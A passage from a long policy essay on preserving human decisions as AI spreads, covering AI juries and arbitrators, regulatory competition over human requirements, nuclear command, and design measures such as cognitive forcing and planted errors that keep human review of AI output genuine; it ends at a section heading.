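The panel that discussed the trial afterwards was mostly critical. Law professor Eisha Jain called the trial "absolutely dystopian". She pointed out that real jurors talk about their own lives, such as how they behaved at 15, and she doubted that an AI would ever ask why the case was in a criminal court. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that models had reported a confidence of about 0.55 while giving their verdict as undecided. If that meant 55% sure of guilt, the verdict should have been not guilty, so the models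 may not have understood the standard of proof.

Today's models could probably apply the standard correctly, and a developer could tell them that they may acquit even when the law calls for a conviction. But the developer, or the state that hired it, would then decide how often that happened. Prosecutors also can't rehearse a case in front of the jurors who will decide it. If every court used the same few models, a prosecutor could try a case on them hundreds of times and keep the version that won the most convictions.

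Kennedy thinks AI should not serve on criminal juries, because people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he also made the best argument for AI juries, that most defendants never get a jury at all. "Compare an AI trial to no trial," he said. An innocent defendant who would otherwise take a plea might well choose a jury of three chatbots. If a state offered that choice, even fewer defendants would use their right to a human jury, though the right itself would not change.

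### How a dispute leaves the courts

People can already take civil disputes out of court through arbitration, a private trial before someone the parties choose and pay. Many agree to it in a contract long before any dispute arises, giving up the right to have a judge or jury decide the case. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes these clauses generally binding in the United States. If a customer sues anyway, the company can ask the judge to halt the lawsuit, and the judge mainly checks whether a valid agreement covers the dispute. If one does, the arbitrator hears the case and issues an award, which the winner can enforce like any judgment once a court confirms it.

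Smaller disputes may not even reach an arbitrator. By the early 2010s, eBay's complaints system was handling about 60 million disputes a year, most of them without anyone at eBay taking part. A buyer can usually still sue over a $40 lamp, but hardly anyone will.

### The AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, the best-known American provider of arbitration, opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both sides must opt in. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the steps:

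1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final award.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the system as "a supervised workflow", not a robot judge. The human arbitrator keeps formal authority, but their real authority depends on how much work they do before signing. The association claims savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time. Some of these savings must come from people reading and writing less, which may do no harm if the AI has sorted the invoices correctly.

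Letting the parties check the summaries is a good idea because they know the dispute better than anyone. But they never see the draft award, so they cannot object to it before the arbitrator signs, unlike the city in *Anderson v. Bessemer City*. The association could easily fix this by showing both sides the draft and giving them a week to object.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

A customer of Steam, Valve's online game shop, brought the first American challenge to an arbitration award over an arbitrator's alleged use of AI. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, the customer, LaPaglia (2025), asked a federal court in California to cancel an award in Valve's favour. Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays.

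LaPaglia argued that his contract required a human to decide the case because it promised a neutral arbitrator and a reasoned decision. As evidence of AI use, he pointed to statements in the award that had no source in the record, including a remark about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk for his lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether the passage looked machine-written, and ChatGPT answered that the style suggested it was.

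That last item is close to worthless as evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably tell who wrote a paragraph. The unsourced facts are better evidence, but humans also add things they half remember. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for citations that AI had made up, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), from a blog whose founder would accept AI judges, traced the quotation to an editor's note printed with the case.

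In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition without ruling on the question about AI. Federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and LaPaglia's claim was too small. His original complaint involved antitrust law, but under *Badgerow v. Walters*, a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, a court asked to cancel an award cannot base its jurisdiction on the underlying dispute. People with small claims are therefore the least likely to get a federal court to examine how an arbitrator reached a decision.

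### Whether an arbitrator has to be human

French law explicitly allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators, as Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) notes. England's Arbitration Act 1996 implies the same by providing that an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends on the arbitrator's death. The American statute refers to arbitrators but doesn't define them. Its drafters clearly had people in mind, but no American court seems to have ruled on an award issued by a machine alone. Two companies might also avoid the question by agreeing in an ordinary contract to accept a program's answer, much as they now tie a price to a published index.

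In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award after finding that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his role to AI. The award had rejected a C$1.2 million claim against a health authority because it was filed too late, and every legal source in the award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the decision himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI as they would use a clerk, and that minor use need not invalidate an award, but here the invented sources were the only legal support for the reasoning.

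The annulment is notable because courts rarely disturb awards. An American court can cancel an award for fraud, bias or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave, but generally not for errors of fact or law. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands "however good, bad, or ugly". In England the challenger must show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, and loses the right to object to a problem that it could have found with reasonable diligence but did not raise during the arbitration. Mayer Brown warns that a party who misses an opponent's invented citation during the case may be unable to complain about it later.

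Volokh would judge a decision only by its quality. Courts that review arbitration awards instead let a bad award stand if the appointed arbitrator made it fairly, and may annul a sound one if someone else made it. That approach makes sense only if the parties chose the arbitrator because they trusted that person's judgment. This limited review also means that a human arbitrator who skims an AI's draft does more damage than a trial judge who does the same, since an appeals court can correct the judge's mistakes of law.

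### Consent and speed

Defenders of private forums answer that the parties agreed to them. Two building firms disputing an unpaid invoice can compare an AI arbitrator with a human one, and either firm can refuse the AI. If both want a faster, cheaper decision, a law that stops them does not clearly protect anyone. The public loses a published ruling that few people would have read.

The argument is much weaker for people who never negotiated the clause. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau surveyed credit card holders for a 2015 study, three-quarters did not know whether their agreement had an arbitration clause. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that more than half of non-union private-sector workers in the United States were bound by one. The association requires both parties to opt in to its AI arbitrator, but it plans to offer the arbitrator in other kinds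 of case. If it ever accepted consent given in advance, a company could obtain that consent by adding one sentence to its terms of service, which customers who had overlooked the arbitration clause would probably not notice either.

Cases can also return to court. In 2024 Valve removed arbitration from its customer agreement while law firms were bringing claims against it in bulk. Companies usually pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration, so thousands of small claims at once can cost more than a lawsuit. An AI arbitrator that cut those fees would let more customers afford to bring a claim, but it would also reduce the expense that has pushed some companies back to the courts.

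Consent means much more when someone gives it after the dispute has begun, knowing what is at stake and who or what will decide. Congress adopted a similar rule in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment claims, letting the person who brings the claim choose court despite an earlier arbitration clause. Extending that rule to AI arbitration of consumer and employment claims would still leave two building firms free to use AI arbitration, and would let someone with a $300 complaint decide whether a quick AI decision is good enough.

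## Whether competition between jurisdictions erodes human requirements

Ohio's bill against AI personhood would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager. Delaware is considering a law that would let an AI agent run a company. If both became law, a business that wanted an AI manager could register in Delaware. The Consumer Choice Center, which opposes the Ohio bill, makes a similar argument in *Married to the Wrong Idea*, predicting that capital and talent will flow to states with lighter rules on AI, such as Utah and Texas.

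Regulatory competition, in which jurisdictions change their laws to attract or keep business, could in theory remove a human requirement that voters in every state want to keep. Arbitration, by contrast, takes disputes away from human judges without changing the law.

### A two-state game

Suppose two neighbouring states both require a human to approve some service. While both keep the rule, each state gets 3 units of benefit, 1 of which comes from the protection the rule provides. If only one state drops the rule, business worth 2 units moves there from the other. The table gives State A's result first.

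| | State B keeps the rule | State B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A's legislators can reason as follows.

1. If B keeps its rule, we get 3 by keeping ours and 4 by dropping it.
2. If B drops its rule, we get 1 by keeping ours and 2 by dropping it.
3. We should therefore drop ours, whatever B does.

B's legislators reason the same way, so both states drop the rule and get 2 each. Neither has won any business, because they are still equally attractive, and both have lost the protection. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and critics of regulatory competition call it a race to the bottom.

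The result depends on how much the protection is worth to a state, *p*, and the value of the business that would move, *b*. A state that drops the rule alone gets 3 − *p* + *b*, and one that keeps it alone gets 3 − *b*. A state gains by dropping the rule only if *b* is greater than *p*, whatever its neighbour does. If *p* is 1 and business worth only 0.5 could move, a state that dropped the rule alone would get 2.5 instead of 3, so both would keep it.

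A national government can also change the result by penalising any state that drops the rule, as long as the penalty is greater than 1. The states may keep the rule even without a penalty, because they face the same choice every year. Suppose each threatens to drop its rule for good if the other does. The first to drop gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so a state gains nothing overall by dropping first if it values each year at least half as much as the one before. But the threat works poorly if businesses that have moved don't come back.

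Small states have the most reason to be first to drop a consumer protection, because doing so exposes few of their own residents (low *p*) and can win business from the whole country (high *b*).

The game assumes the rule is worth having. If a licensing rule mainly protects professionals' incomes, *p* is negative and both states gain by dropping it.

### Why competition might improve rules

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described a model in which towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and residents choose among them by moving. In Tiebout's model, a town with high taxes and bad schools loses residents to its neighbours. On this view, one state could require human doctors and another allow cheaper AI ones, and people could live under the rule they prefer. The argument works best when moving is easy and the people who choose a rule also live with its consequences.

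The best-known dispute about such competition concerns why so many large American companies incorporate in Delaware although few have their headquarters there. William Cary, a former head of the federal securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted them by favouring managers over shareholders, and that other states had to do the same. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies whose managers could cheat them, so managers who wanted to raise money cheaply would choose a state whose law protected shareholders, and states would compete to provide such law.

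Winter's reply is fairly persuasive about shareholders, who can look up where a company is incorporated before they buy. But it does not apply to people who never chose to deal with the company, and many human requirements protect such people. LoPucki (2018) objects in *Algorithmic Entities* that a state's company law also determines who may control a company and what the police can find out about them, which affects people far beyond its investors.

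Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car emissions. Manufacturers met the limits to keep selling there, and other states then adopted them. The law professor Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU, known as the "Brussels effect". The effect occurs when a market is too big for companies to abandon, when the rule protects consumers who won't move away, and when making a separate version for other markets costs too much.

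Human requirements often don't spread beyond the jurisdiction that imposes them, because companies can easily follow different rules in different places. An insurer can have doctors review its Californian denials and let software handle the rest, whereas a carmaker needs separate production lines to build two engines. Rules about how a product is built should spread more easily. Companies may well design a single AI system with the override controls that the EU AI Act requires and sell it everywhere, though buyers elsewhere would be free to leave the controls unused.

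*The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson, 2025) argues that states often converge on moderate rules instead of racing to the bottom. Companies want familiar rules, compatible rules are more useful to everyone, and a state that stays close to the mainstream is less likely to provoke federal intervention. *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* (Fox, 2000) found both a modest race to the bottom and a race to the top in competition law.

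### How often races happen

In 2008 Congressman Barney Frank told a conference that businesses could effectively resist new rules by threatening to leave. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux asked him whether Congress had any way to assess such threats. She writes in *Antitrust Regulation* that he said lawmakers needed scholars' help with that kind of question.

She and Bruce Carruthers then spent several years reviewing the research on labour, the environment, company law and finance. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, set two conditions for a regulatory race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely. Politics within each jurisdiction usually produced a mixture of rules, much as Tiebout described, and where rules did converge, governments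 had more often harmonised them deliberately or copied one another. Lamoreaux found that even the standard example, New Jersey's sale of company charters from 1889, was "to say the least, overstated".

This is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a rule will drive business away, including the opponents of Ohio's bill. But most of the activities in the review involve factories, workers or offices, which are expensive to move, so the review is weaker evidence about services that software can deliver from anywhere. It also does not rule out an occasional race to the bottom. One such race weakened a consumer protection across most of the United States in only a few years.

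### How credit-card lenders escaped interest caps

In the 1970s most American states capped the interest that banks could charge on credit cards. Nebraska allowed 18% a year on the first $999.99 of a balance and 12% on anything above that. Minnesota allowed only 12%, plus an annual fee of up to $15. The First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska, offered Minnesotans cards at Nebraska's rates. The Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis, which charged a $10 fee to make up for Minnesota's lower cap, complained that it was losing customers and sued.

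In *Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis v. First of Omaha Service Corp* (1978), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an Omaha bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate Nebraska allowed. A federal law of 1864 let a national bank charge the rate allowed by the state where it was "located", and the justices held that this bank was located in Nebraska wherever its customers lived. They accepted that this might weaken other states' interest rate caps, but said that only legislation could correct that.

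At first the ruling affected a few Midwestern banks. *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance* (Vanatta, 2015) shows that it became a national matter because of Citibank. The New York bank had mailed Visa offers across the country and had 5.8 million cards in use when inflation pushed up its borrowing costs. New York's cap on interest rates did not rise with them, so the bank lost money on every purchase it financed, and state legislators would not lift the cap.

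Federal law let Citibank open a bank in another state only if that state invited it. Its lawyers looked for states that had high interest rate caps or none and whose legislatures were still in session, and they narrowed the list to Missouri and South Dakota. Missouri's bankers blocked the move. South Dakota needed jobs, and in March 1980 its legislators invited Citibank by a combined vote of 97 to 3. They also restricted the new bank so that it would not take local customers from South Dakota's own banks. Citibank could then charge New Yorkers any interest rate South Dakota allowed.

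Delaware passed an almost identical law within a year of Citibank's announcement. By 1983, 44 states had loosened or lifted their caps. Iowa had once fought the Omaha bank in court, but by 1984 its governor was writing to out-of-state banks to advertise that the state had no limit on card interest. In 2003, states with 4% of the American population, including South Dakota and Delaware, originated almost three-quarters of the country's credit-card loans.

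Both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions held. A bank moved because of a rule, and states changed their rules to attract or keep banks. South Dakota also fits the point about size, since nearly everyone who paid the higher rates lived outside the state and could not vote in its elections.

But competition was only part of the reason states lifted their caps. South Dakota had lifted its own two months before the invitation, without knowing of Citibank's plans, because its local banks could no longer lend profitably. Inflation would have forced many states to raise their caps anyway. Lifting the caps also had some benefits. Chatterji and Seamans (2010), in *Credit Cards, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, studied 14 states that removed their caps on card interest after the ruling and found that more black Americans became self-employed. Vanatta grants that credit became easier to get, but also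 describes how card debt grew until the financial crisis, and how voters lost their say over what banks could charge them.

Despite its advantage, South Dakota could still lose business to other states. In 1991 its legislators worried that Citibank might leave for Delaware or Nevada, so they cut taxes on bank income above $500 million. Citibank was the only bank in the state that came close to earning that much.

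### Which human requirements can move

Credit cards had worked across state lines for years before the Supreme Court's ruling. Minnesota lost control over the rates its residents paid because of a legal rule that the bank's location, rather than the customer's, determined which state's law applied. Whether a business can escape a human requirement by moving likewise depends on whose law applies.

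| Activity | Whose law usually applies | How a business could escape a human requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Running a company | The place of incorporation | File papers in another state |
| Arbitration | The place and law the contract names | Change a clause |
| Medical care by app | The patient's state | Stop serving patients there |
| Automated decisions about people in the EU | EU law, even for many foreign companies | Stop serving people there |
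| Criminal trials | The place of the crime | None |
| Elections | The place that holds them | None |

An AI can easily be used across state lines, but the law on medical care still gives each state control over whether it may treat people there. Utah's pilots let an AI renew prescriptions for people in Utah, but they do not entitle it to treat anyone in Ohio. If Congress or the courts decided that an AI practises medicine where its company is registered, one permissive state could set the rule for the whole country, as South Dakota did for credit cards. Opponents of AI prescribing should probably worry more about such a change than about any single state's pilot.

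Elections and criminal trials are at the other extreme. A burglary suspect in Leeds cannot choose to be tried in Singapore, and no country will attract business by letting software vote, so *b* is close to zero. The simple game predicts that the human requirement will survive in these cases.

Rivalry between countries can affect human requirements indirectly. A country that settles commercial claims or grants building permits in a day may grow faster than one that takes a year, and its neighbours may feel pressure to keep up. Military rivalry creates stronger pressure, even though armies don't compete to attract business, because an army that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Such rivalry adds to the pressures of cost and speed that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

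However, a slow court does much less damage to a country's economy than a slow air defence does to its survival. Governments can also speed up courts in other ways, such as hiring more judges. The English government proposed to cut jury trials because of its own backlog, not because another country's courts were quicker. When an activity can't move abroad, domestic cost seems a bigger threat to human requirements than foreign competition.

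### Companies run by AI

Running a company is the activity in the table that moves most easily between jurisdictions, and the case that competition erodes human requirements looks strongest there. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that software can already control an American company without any human in charge. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like.

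1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC's operating agreement, which sets out how it is run, makes a program's output binding on the company.
3. The agreement also provides that the LLC will continue if it has no members. Under a model law that more than 20 states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but the agreement can change that.
4. The person leaves, and the program is in control.

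The company can then own a house, sign contracts and sue, although the program has no legal personhood. Bayern argues that the statutes permit this, but gives no example of such a company in operation. He expects lawyers to say that a court would refuse to accept the result, but doubts that anyone would be in a position to object. Someone who sold the company a house, for example, could hardly demand it back just because software decided to buy it.

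Hardly anyone needs the fourth step, because a human member can stay and let the program run everything. Bayern thinks that one person's formal power to change the agreement makes little practical difference. Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons applies to corporations, so it doesn't prevent this arrangement in an LLC.

Bayern has suggested that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked AI control of LLCs. LoPucki thinks competition between jurisdictions would defeat such amendments. A company can incorporate anywhere and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place that chartered it still governs how it is run. If one state banned AI control, people who wanted it would buy a charter from another. He concludes that this competition ends in no meaningful regulation.

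LoPucki adds that a ban would be hard to enforce because governments often don't know who controls a company. In one experiment he cites, the political scientist J. C. Sharman emailed 54 firms in 22 countries that set up companies for clients, and 17 were willing to do so without independent proof of his identity. LoPucki's main fear is crime, since the authorities cannot arrest or imprison a program.

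His account of the incentives is convincing, but he overstates the difficulty of regulation when he calls it "virtually impossible". He concedes that American states can exclude companies chartered elsewhere, within limits that protect interstate trade, and that they generally choose not to. Switzerland requires humans on the governing body of every private company. Delaware, the most successful seller of charters, has kept its human-director rule for corporations, which suggests that not every restriction drives companies away.

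Another of his examples was a federal bill to make companies disclose their real owners. In 2018 he thought it had almost no chance of passing, citing an estimate of 1% for an earlier version. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the law no longer covers the LLCs he was worried about.

Delaware's new proposal would create a type of company designed for AI management. An AI agent would get a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued, inside a regulatory trial that the state supervises, according to Stan (*Delaware AIC*, 2026). Cawley (*This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, 2026) reports that a whole business would need only one human. Quinn (*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026) calls transparency a big open question.

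The plan may be a bid for business, though this motive is an inference. Delaware depends on company fees for a large share of its budget, and it has recently had reason to worry about them. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and the following year Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners. If Bayern is right that an ordinary LLC can already do most of this, the plan would mainly add supervision to something that is already legal, so it could tighten the rules. But a business that dislikes supervision could avoid it by continuing to use an ordinary LLC.

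TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about the plan. Magnuson thinks the risk of such attention from Congress keeps states near the middle. Ohio could make its ban more effective by applying it to any company that does substantial business there, wherever it is incorporated, although Delaware companies would probably challenge that in court.

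### Britain and the EU

Britain kept the EU's rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the data protection regulation, when it left the EU, but a new rule replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A lender's software can now refuse a loan by itself, but the lender has to tell the applicant, who can respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Ramsay's *UK data reform becomes reality* notes that the stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

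Britain has kept a human requirement, but it applies only when someone asks. A person who doesn't know about this right, or is too exhausted to use it, will get only the machine's decision.

Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* summarises the government's stated aims as promoting innovation and economic growth and making things easier for organisations, while still protecting individuals. The wish for growth at home is enough to explain the change, without assuming that Britain also wants to attract AI companies from the EU. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts the change among the biggest departures from EU data protection law since Brexit, but a company that moves to London must still follow EU law when it offers services to people in the EU, so it gains little by leaving. The first condition for a race, that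 firms move because of the rule, therefore seems not to hold.

The EU also puts some pressure on Britain to keep its rules strict. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate. Mondaq's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* raised the possibility that the change would affect that decision, but the Commission renewed its approval in December 2025. The risk of losing approval did not prevent the change, though it may have discouraged a more radical one.

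In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen its own rules. One proposal would have made clear that a company can rely on Article 22's exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. This would have removed the obvious objection that automating such a decision is hardly necessary when a person could make it. National governments resisted, and the digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of their first compromise text omitted the change.

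Changes to the AI Act progressed more easily. By June 2026 the two parts of the package had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), because negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May. The resulting 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems lets a company, for now, sell recruitment software in the EU without having to design it for human oversight.

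SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the stated aim of this part was to simplify the AI Act while maintaining its level of protection. The Commission also pointed out, correctly, that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. It has said openly that it wants European business to be more competitive, so we know competition played a part. But that doesn't show that companies were leaving because of the human oversight rules in particular. A delay also keeps the duty in law, and governments refused to weaken Article 22 under the same competitive pressure. This outcome is closer to Carruthers and Lamoreaux's mixture of rules than to a race.

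### When a national government overrides the states

Cary proposed a national minimum standard to remedy a race among states. Swire, a law professor, similarly argues that competition between American states would probably fail badly if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. In the two-state game, a national minimum guarantees each state a payoff of 3 by stopping the other from dropping the rule.

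But a national government can also stop states from *keeping* a rule. If it overrides their laws without setting its own standard, both states end up in the bottom right corner of the table, where each gets 2, without either making a choice.

American politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their rules on AI and automated decisions for ten years. It could well have suspended California's requirement that a doctor make the final decision to deny care, and it would have made Illinois's ban on AI therapy hard to adopt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but President Trump signed one that December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.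 The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

The order's stated reasons were that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially small ones, and that the United States has to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. Critics infer that large technology companies, which had lobbied for a federal override, wanted fewer rules. Both explanations may be true. The complaint about 50 sets of rules is reasonable, and it also has a democratic basis. If California's rule becomes the national standard because companies won't make two versions, people in Texas live under a law they had no vote on, as Minnesotans did with Nebraska's interest rates. A federal minimum would address part of that complaint, and a single federal standard with a human requirement would resolve all of it. An override alone gives companies uniformity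 by removing the human requirement.

Exempting some firms from state law can also change how their competitors behave, as happened in the mortgage market. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks ruled that state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* found that national banks then made many more loans with risky terms, such as penalties for early repayment and balances that grow over time, than lenders the ruling did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors also offered more of these loans, as far as state law still let them. Similarly, if a federal law freed some health insurers from state requirements to use human reviewers, insurers still bound by those requirements might cut their reviewers' time to match the savings.

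### Human control of nuclear weapons

States can also avoid a race by agreeing with each other. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made this statement, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that Biden was about to leave office at the time.

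The statement is a single sentence in a summary of a meeting. It doesn't define human control, provide a way for either side to check on the other, or set a penalty for breaking it. It is not a treaty, and it doesn't bind Russia or any other nuclear power. Verification would be difficult because, although inspectors can count missiles, a government could change the software that controls them after the inspectors leave.

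It also covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack depends on what the warning systems show and which options the staff present. If AI produces both, the president may formally control the weapons but have little real authority over their use. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

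The statement is still defensible because it may not need much enforcement. It is hard to see what a leader would gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the two-state game, in which each side wants to drop the rule whatever the other does, may not apply here. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, but even Perimeter reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. If each side would keep human control anyway, saying so in public is useful mainly to reassure the other.

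With ordinary weapons, by contrast, each side has a reason to drop human approval first, because a drone that doesn't wait for permission may win the fight. An agreement would have to overcome that incentive. On military AI in general, the same readout records only that the two leaders stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

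## Ways to keep the human decision real

A law can require a human decision for decades while the officials it names sign whatever the AI proposes. Researchers, regulators and a few legislatures have suggested ways to make sure the officials actually decide. Experimenters have tested some of these methods well and others hardly at all, and almost all of them take extra time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

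A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to look for reasons to accept it. An office can prevent this by hiding the answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a habitual response and force the person to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that medicine and aviation used them before they were applied to AI, for example as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

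Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the same advice. These are the results for finding the ingredient:

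| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first were correct more than three times as often as people who saw its advice at once, but still much less often than people who had no AI. Having to think first did not make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they were correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw its advice at once. That five-point loss would explain why overall accuracy didn't improve, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

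The three versions worked about equally well, so a short compulsory wait may be as effective as a recorded answer. People also tended to resist the AI's mistakes best when using the designs they liked and trusted least, so offices that let staff choose the software may end up with a less protective design.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments about violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. Linking each claim in a recommendation to the page of the file that supports it may therefore help, because it makes the claim easier to check.

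Making review easier does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display of an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI on programming tasks. They were often very confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects.

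Recording the human's view first can also preserve evidence. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, argues that officers should describe an incident before they see any video of it, because later information can overwrite a memory. If the report is only an AI's summary of the body-camera recording, a court no longer has the officer's own account as evidence separate from the video.

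### Planting errors to see who notices

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was planted. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors. Planted errors can expose rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who approves everything will approve them too. They also give reviewers something to find, which helps because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear.

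Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better on covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But the planted images were easier to spot than real threats, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch a smaller share of real bombs.

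The number of tests also matters. About 100 per person were enough to rank the screeners roughly when the images were hard enough. If a low score could affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable measure, which took 214 tests on average. As the screeners' scores rose over four years, the tests became worse at telling them apart, so an office has to keep replacing the easy ones.

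Axon sells police departments a tool called Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a police report. It can insert silly sentences into the draft, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that the officer reads it. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that most agencies say they wouldn't use this feature. The test is crude, since noticing a squirrel shows only that someone read the draft. A wrong date or a misheard name would better test whether the officer compared the draft with what happened, but an agency that planted such errors would have to make sure it removed them.

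Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests in *Human review* that organisations test reviewers through "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. It also expects organisations to log each reviewer's overrides and the reasons for them.

### Time and written reasons

These measures don't help a reviewer who has no time. Caseload limits and minimum review times are meant to prevent bulk signing like that of Cigna's doctors. There is little evidence for any particular limit, but concentration clearly declines over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The airport in Buser's study usually moved people to another task after about 20 minutes.

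A limit on files per day is better than a minimum number of minutes per file. Staff can meet a minimum by leaving a file open without reading it, and a simple claim may need only one minute. Either rule costs money or creates a queue, and for the people waiting, getting the benefit sooner may matter more than a careful review.

Requiring officials to write their own reasons also slows them down, but Stanley cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson's argument that having to justify a stop or a search in writing reminds officers of the limits on their power. A chatbot can now write the justification, so the rule has to cover how officials produce it. Stanley suggests letting officers dictate an account, which saves typing but still leaves the thinking to them. A computer then transcribes and tidies the account, and the recording is kept for comparison.

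An office should require the official to write a sentence explaining the decision, whether he or she accepts or rejects the machine's recommendation. Otherwise accepting it is the easier choice, as it was in the Polish job centres.

### Better options and a safer default

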